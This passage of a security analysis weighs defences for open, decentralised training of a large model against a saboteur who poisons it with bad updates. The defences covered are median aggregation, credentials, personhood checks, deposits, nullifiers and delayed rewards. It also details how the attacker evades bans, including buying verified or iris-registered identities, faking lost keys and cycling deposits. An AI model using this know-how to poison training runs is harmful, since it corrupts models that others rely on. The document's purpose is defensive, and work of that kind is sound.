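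When five fake participants sent identical random numbers, taking the median of the updates kept the score at 0.892. With ten fakes, half of all participants, the score fell to 0.500. When the ten fakes instead trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, it fell to 0.186 because the model learned to predict the opposite outcomes.

Tertulino and colleagues then accepted only updates from hospitals with a credential. The system rejected all 15,785 updates that fake identities tried to register during training, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design. To use a fake identity, an attacker must now deceive or corrupt the credential's issuer.

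The credentials didn't protect the model from attacks by real hospitals. Under plain averaging, the average score fell from 0.872 to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Combining the credentials with the median gave a score of about 0.893 in both cases. The two defences support each other because the median works only while attackers are a minority, and the credentials stop one attacker from inventing enough hospitals to form a majority.

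This system isn't anonymous, because a public ledger records who sent each update. The software includes zero-knowledge membership proofs, but Tertulino and colleagues didn't evaluate them. With blind issuance, as in VeilFL, the issuer could still check a hospital's licence and would know that the hospital had joined, but not which updates it sent.

Outside a licensed profession, identity checks are easier to fool. A website might ask for a selfie with a driving licence, but AI can produce a convincing one. Attackers can also buy accounts that someone else has registered. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists shops that advertise "verified" accounts with banks and payment companies, and Gmail accounts from about $1.37. If an email address were enough to join a run, Ben would pay 5 cents for each undetected update.

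A strict check at registration doesn't control what happens to the account afterwards. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes "relay" services that resell access to AI models, mostly to Chinese-speaking customers. The AI company Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie, but a genuine user can pass such a check and then let strangers use the account.

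### One credential per person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposed them because AI systems can increasingly pass as people online. It recommends that issuers store as little information as possible and periodically require holders to renew their credentials or prove themselves again. A holder has a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites and the issuer cannot link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

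If a website suspends a pseudonym, the person behind it can't sign up there again with the same credential. In a training run, however, using one pseudonym throughout would link all of Ana's updates. The run could instead use the personhood credential only at registration, to check that she hasn't registered before, and then blindly sign the secret used to generate her round pseudonyms.

Adler and colleagues don't want a single worldwide issuer, because it would have too much power. They prefer several issuers, each of which gives a person only one credential, so a determined person would have a handful of identities instead of thousands. If a run accepted five issuers, Ben could use five identities in turn and get about 135 undetected updates through. The run could accept only one issuer, but then anyone that issuer refused could not take part. About 850 million people have no official identity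 document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite.

They also worry about people who pass the check and hand the account to a bot. In a World Wide Web Consortium mailing-list discussion of the proposal, van Deventer asked whether limits such as two uses an hour could help, and how anyone would enforce them. In a training run, round pseudonyms already limit each credential to one use per round. This stops someone from using a lent credential to send twenty updates at once, but Ben could still rent a new one after each ban.

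*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines personhood credentials with credentials that people give each other to confirm real-world contact. Trusted authorities still establish that each person is unique, and the personal contacts add evidence of reputation. This division avoids the problem Douceur identified with vouchers, as long as nobody can create an extra identity by vouching for it.

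### World ID and the market for identities

The best-known attempt to register each person only once is World ID, by Tools for Humanity. People look into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their face and irises. According to Tools for Humanity's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the iris images into a code, checks that the person has not already registered, and sends the encrypted images to their phone. In early 2026, the trade news site Biometric Update reported over 17 million verified people.

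Ben could get a new identity by paying someone else to look into the Orb. In 2023, people in China, where the app wasn't available, were buying registrations made with the irises of people in Cambodia and African countries. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* cites a price of $30 or less. According to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, the project, then called Worldcoin, replied that the main problem was people selling their IDs after verification. For a training run this makes little difference, since in both cases the buyer gets a valid identity tied to someone else's irises.

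Prices may have fallen a lot since then. In April 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT alleged that online shops were selling verified accounts for as little as 50 cents, according to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million*. This is one critic's claim, reported second-hand, and the cheapest accounts may not work for long. But at 50 cents an account, Ben would pay less than 2 cents for each undetected update.

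World can now check that the person using an ID is the one who registered it. Its product for Zoom calls, which became generally available in October 2026, compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with the video from the call. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that one check lasts 24 hours by default and that employers can extend this to 30 days.

A daily selfie would make rented identities more expensive for a slow attacker, who would need the seller to take a new one every morning, but it would make little difference to a fast one. With p = 0.1 and q = 3, Ben uses up an identity in 30 rounds on average, or about ten and a half hours at Covenant-72B's pace, so the coordinator would usually have banned him before the next selfie was due.

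Several governments have objected to the Orb, so a run that relied on it would shut out honest people. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner banned the scans there in May 2024, judging it "unnecessary and excessive" to collect pictures of people's faces and irises. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in May 2025, and the Philippines' privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October. Consent was the deciding issue in both the Kenyan and Philippine decisions, because the project had offered people its cryptocurrency for a scan. Those payments would also help explain why so many people had an ID they were willing to sell.

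### Deposits and registration fees

A run can itself set the price of an identity by charging a registration fee. Adler and colleagues criticise payments as a way to keep bots off websites, because they burden poorer users most and don't deter attackers who expect a large profit. The first objection matters less when contributors already need eight B200s. At $4 per GPU-hour, an honest contributor who takes part in 1,000 rounds spends about $10,700 on computing, so a $300 fee adds 3% to that. Ben has to pay the fee again every 30 rounds, which nearly doubles his costs.

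A deposit is easier on honest contributors because they get it back, but it ties up their money, and they lose it if the coordinator bans them by mistake. The deposit has to be $2,700 to make each of Ben's 27 undetected updates cost him $100. Under the rule that resets faults every 20 rounds, an honest contributor had a 4.9% chance of a mistaken ban within 1,000 rounds, so honest contributors would lose about $130 each on average.

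The rate-limiting nullifier, a tool from anonymous messaging, lets the system take a deposit without knowing whose it is. It gives each contributor a secret straight line for every round:

y = u + s × x.

Here u is the contributor's permanent secret, s is a slope computed from u and the round, and x is a hash of the update. With each update, the contributor reveals x and y and proves in zero knowledge that the point (x, y) lies on the line defined by u and s. One point reveals nothing about u, because lines with every possible u pass through it, but two different points on the same line determine the line and therefore u.

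Suppose Ben's secret is 7, his slope this round is 5, and all results are remainders after division by 23. He sends two updates whose hashes are 2 and 4. The values of y are 7 + 5 × 2 = 17 and 7 + 5 × 4 = 27, which is 4 mod 23. Anyone can compute the slope as (4 − 17) / (4 − 2). Since −13 is 10 mod 23, this is 10 / 2 = 5. Subtracting 5 × 2 from 17 gives Ben's secret, 7, and whoever finds it can claim his deposit.

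If Ben's round pseudonyms come from the same secret, everyone can also recompute them and find his earlier updates. This would help a coordinator remove his poison. But it would harshly punish Ana if her computer crashed and she accidentally sent a second version of an update. The method also catches only people who send too many updates, and Ben can poison a model with one per round.

For other faults, a run could refund deposits only to contributors who prove that nothing on the blacklist is theirs, using the same proof as BLAC. Ben can't give this proof, so he doesn't get his deposit back. The run should delay refunds long enough to discover late faults.

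With q = 3, Ben can commit two faults, collect his deposit while he is still in good standing, and rejoin with a clean record. Each time, he gets about 18 undetected updates through and pays nothing for the identity. Deducting a third of the deposit for every fault could close this loophole, but an honest contributor would then lose money for a single accident.

### Computing power and clusters of GPUs

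Training is a test of computing power. According to Lidin and colleagues, each contributor to Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs and had twenty minutes to compute in each round. Someone with only eight GPUs could not do two contributors' work in that time. Contributors reveal nothing personal by taking this test, and it is hard to fake, but it excludes nearly everyone. It also doesn't stop Ben from returning, since he still has his GPUs or can rent others.

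Someone with 80 GPUs could register as one strong contributor or ten ordinary ones. Gauntlet's payments are designed to favour the single strong contributor, to encourage people with many GPUs to combine them. Lidin and colleagues subtract the run's lowest score from each contributor's score, square the result, and divide the rewards in proportion to these squares. Suppose a contributor with 80 GPUs exceeds the lowest score by ten times as much as a contributor with 8 GPUs does. The larger contributor earns 100 shares, whereas ten of the smaller ones earn 1 share each, or 10 in total.

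A saboteur has the opposite incentive, because every update in the average has the same weight. With 17 updates per round, one strong contributor controls 6% of the average and ten ordinary ones control 59%. A saboteur may accept the smaller payment in exchange for this influence, since an attacker who wants to ruin a competitor's model isn't after the rewards.

A limit of one credential per person also suits companies poorly. A firm with 200 employees can honestly obtain 200 personhood credentials. If the coordinator bans one, the firm can use another employee's credential on the same machines, and the remaining 199 identities would give it about 5,400 undetected updates. But an engineer who manages clusters for two unrelated universities could register only one of them.

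An issuer could instead give one credential to each company, but starting another company is easy in many countries. The issuer would have to find out who owns and controls each applicant, and treat firms with the same owner as one contributor. Giving one credential to each machine is no better when people rent machines. A banned contributor could rent another server, and the next customer would get the banned one.

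Checking owners by hand might be practical for a run as small as Covenant-72B. It had about 70 known IDs, so one person could have called everybody. Blind issuance would keep the updates unlinkable afterwards. But Covenant-72B was meant to let strangers join without asking, which they could no longer do, and the issuer would hold a list of everyone who took part.

### Lost keys and renewed credentials

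Suppose Ana's disk fails and she loses the secret behind her credential, so she asks the issuer for a new credential. Ben, whom the coordinator has just banned, claims the same thing happened to him. With blind issuance, the issuer doesn't know either secret, so it can't tell which of the two is on the blacklist. If it gives both of them new credentials, Ben can get another 27 undetected updates just by sending an email.

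Adler and colleagues note the same conflict. Easy replacement makes stolen credentials less valuable, because the owner will soon cancel them, but it also weakens the limit of one credential per person. The issuer could allow one replacement a year or make people wait a month for a replacement, but the wait would also make Ana miss a month of training.

An issuer that knows the secrets, as WhiteCloak's does, can give Ana her old ID back and leave Ben with his banned one, but it can also recognise both of them in every round. Several issuers could prevent this by each holding part of a key and jointly computing the secret from the account, so that an account always gets the same secret and no single issuer learns it. However, anyone who impersonated Ana could then recover her secret.

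VeilFL offers another way to check Ben's claim that he lost his secret. Once he has three faults, the identification committee can find his entry in the directory, so the issuer could refuse him a new secret. If he reported the loss after his second fault, however, the committee would not yet be allowed to look him up, and he would start again with no faults.

Contributors also need new credentials when their old ones expire or the issuer changes its keys. A ban carries over only if the new credential contains the old secret, as VeilFL requires. If everyone could choose a new secret at renewal, everyone on the blacklist could return. In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, a revoked hospital couldn't rejoin by presenting an old credential again, but a new credential did readmit it, so the ban lasted only as long as the issuer refused to issue one.

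Sold credentials cause a similar problem. IDs on Covenant-72B's blockchain can change owners, so a ban may fall on someone who has just bought the banned ID. But if the run lifts bans for new owners, Ben can escape his by selling his ID to himself. It is safer for faults to stay with the credential and for buyers to take the risk.

### Getting paid without giving away who you are

Payment can undo most of this privacy. Gauntlet's validator posts each contributor's share of the rewards on the blockchain, which then pays the contributors in cryptocurrency. If Ana changed her pseudonym every round but always gave the same payment address, anyone could link her updates. Using a new address each round would help only until she spent money from several addresses in one transaction. A large payment that follows an unusually good update can also link her address to that update.

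Chaum's blind signatures were meant for this kind of problem. The coordinator could blindly sign a token for each accepted update, and Ana could later exchange her tokens for money under her own name. If all tokens look alike, the coordinator can't match them with updates, even if it rewards a better update with three tokens instead of one. Ana should wait, ideally until a day when everyone exchanges their tokens, and exchange hers a hundred at a time. If she exchanged three tokens minutes after a round in which only one update had earned three, the coordinator would know whose it was.

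Rewards also help to pay for poisoning. Ben's 30 updates cost $320 in computing and $30 for the identity, and 27 of them earn a reward. If the run pays $13 per accepted update, he recovers the full $350. An honest contributor needs at least $10.70 per update to cover the computing, so a run that gives honest contributors a profit of a little over 20% also pays for Ben's attack, including his next identity.

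The run could hold back each reward for 100 rounds and cancel it if the contributor is banned in the meantime. Every token would have to contain the contributor's secret, so that only someone who can prove they aren't on the blacklist can exchange it. This would also stop Ben from passing his tokens to a friend. He would usually be banned before his first payment and lose all 27. Honest newcomers wouldn't have to raise a deposit, but they would work for almost a day and a half before being paid, and a mistaken ban could cost them up to $1,300.
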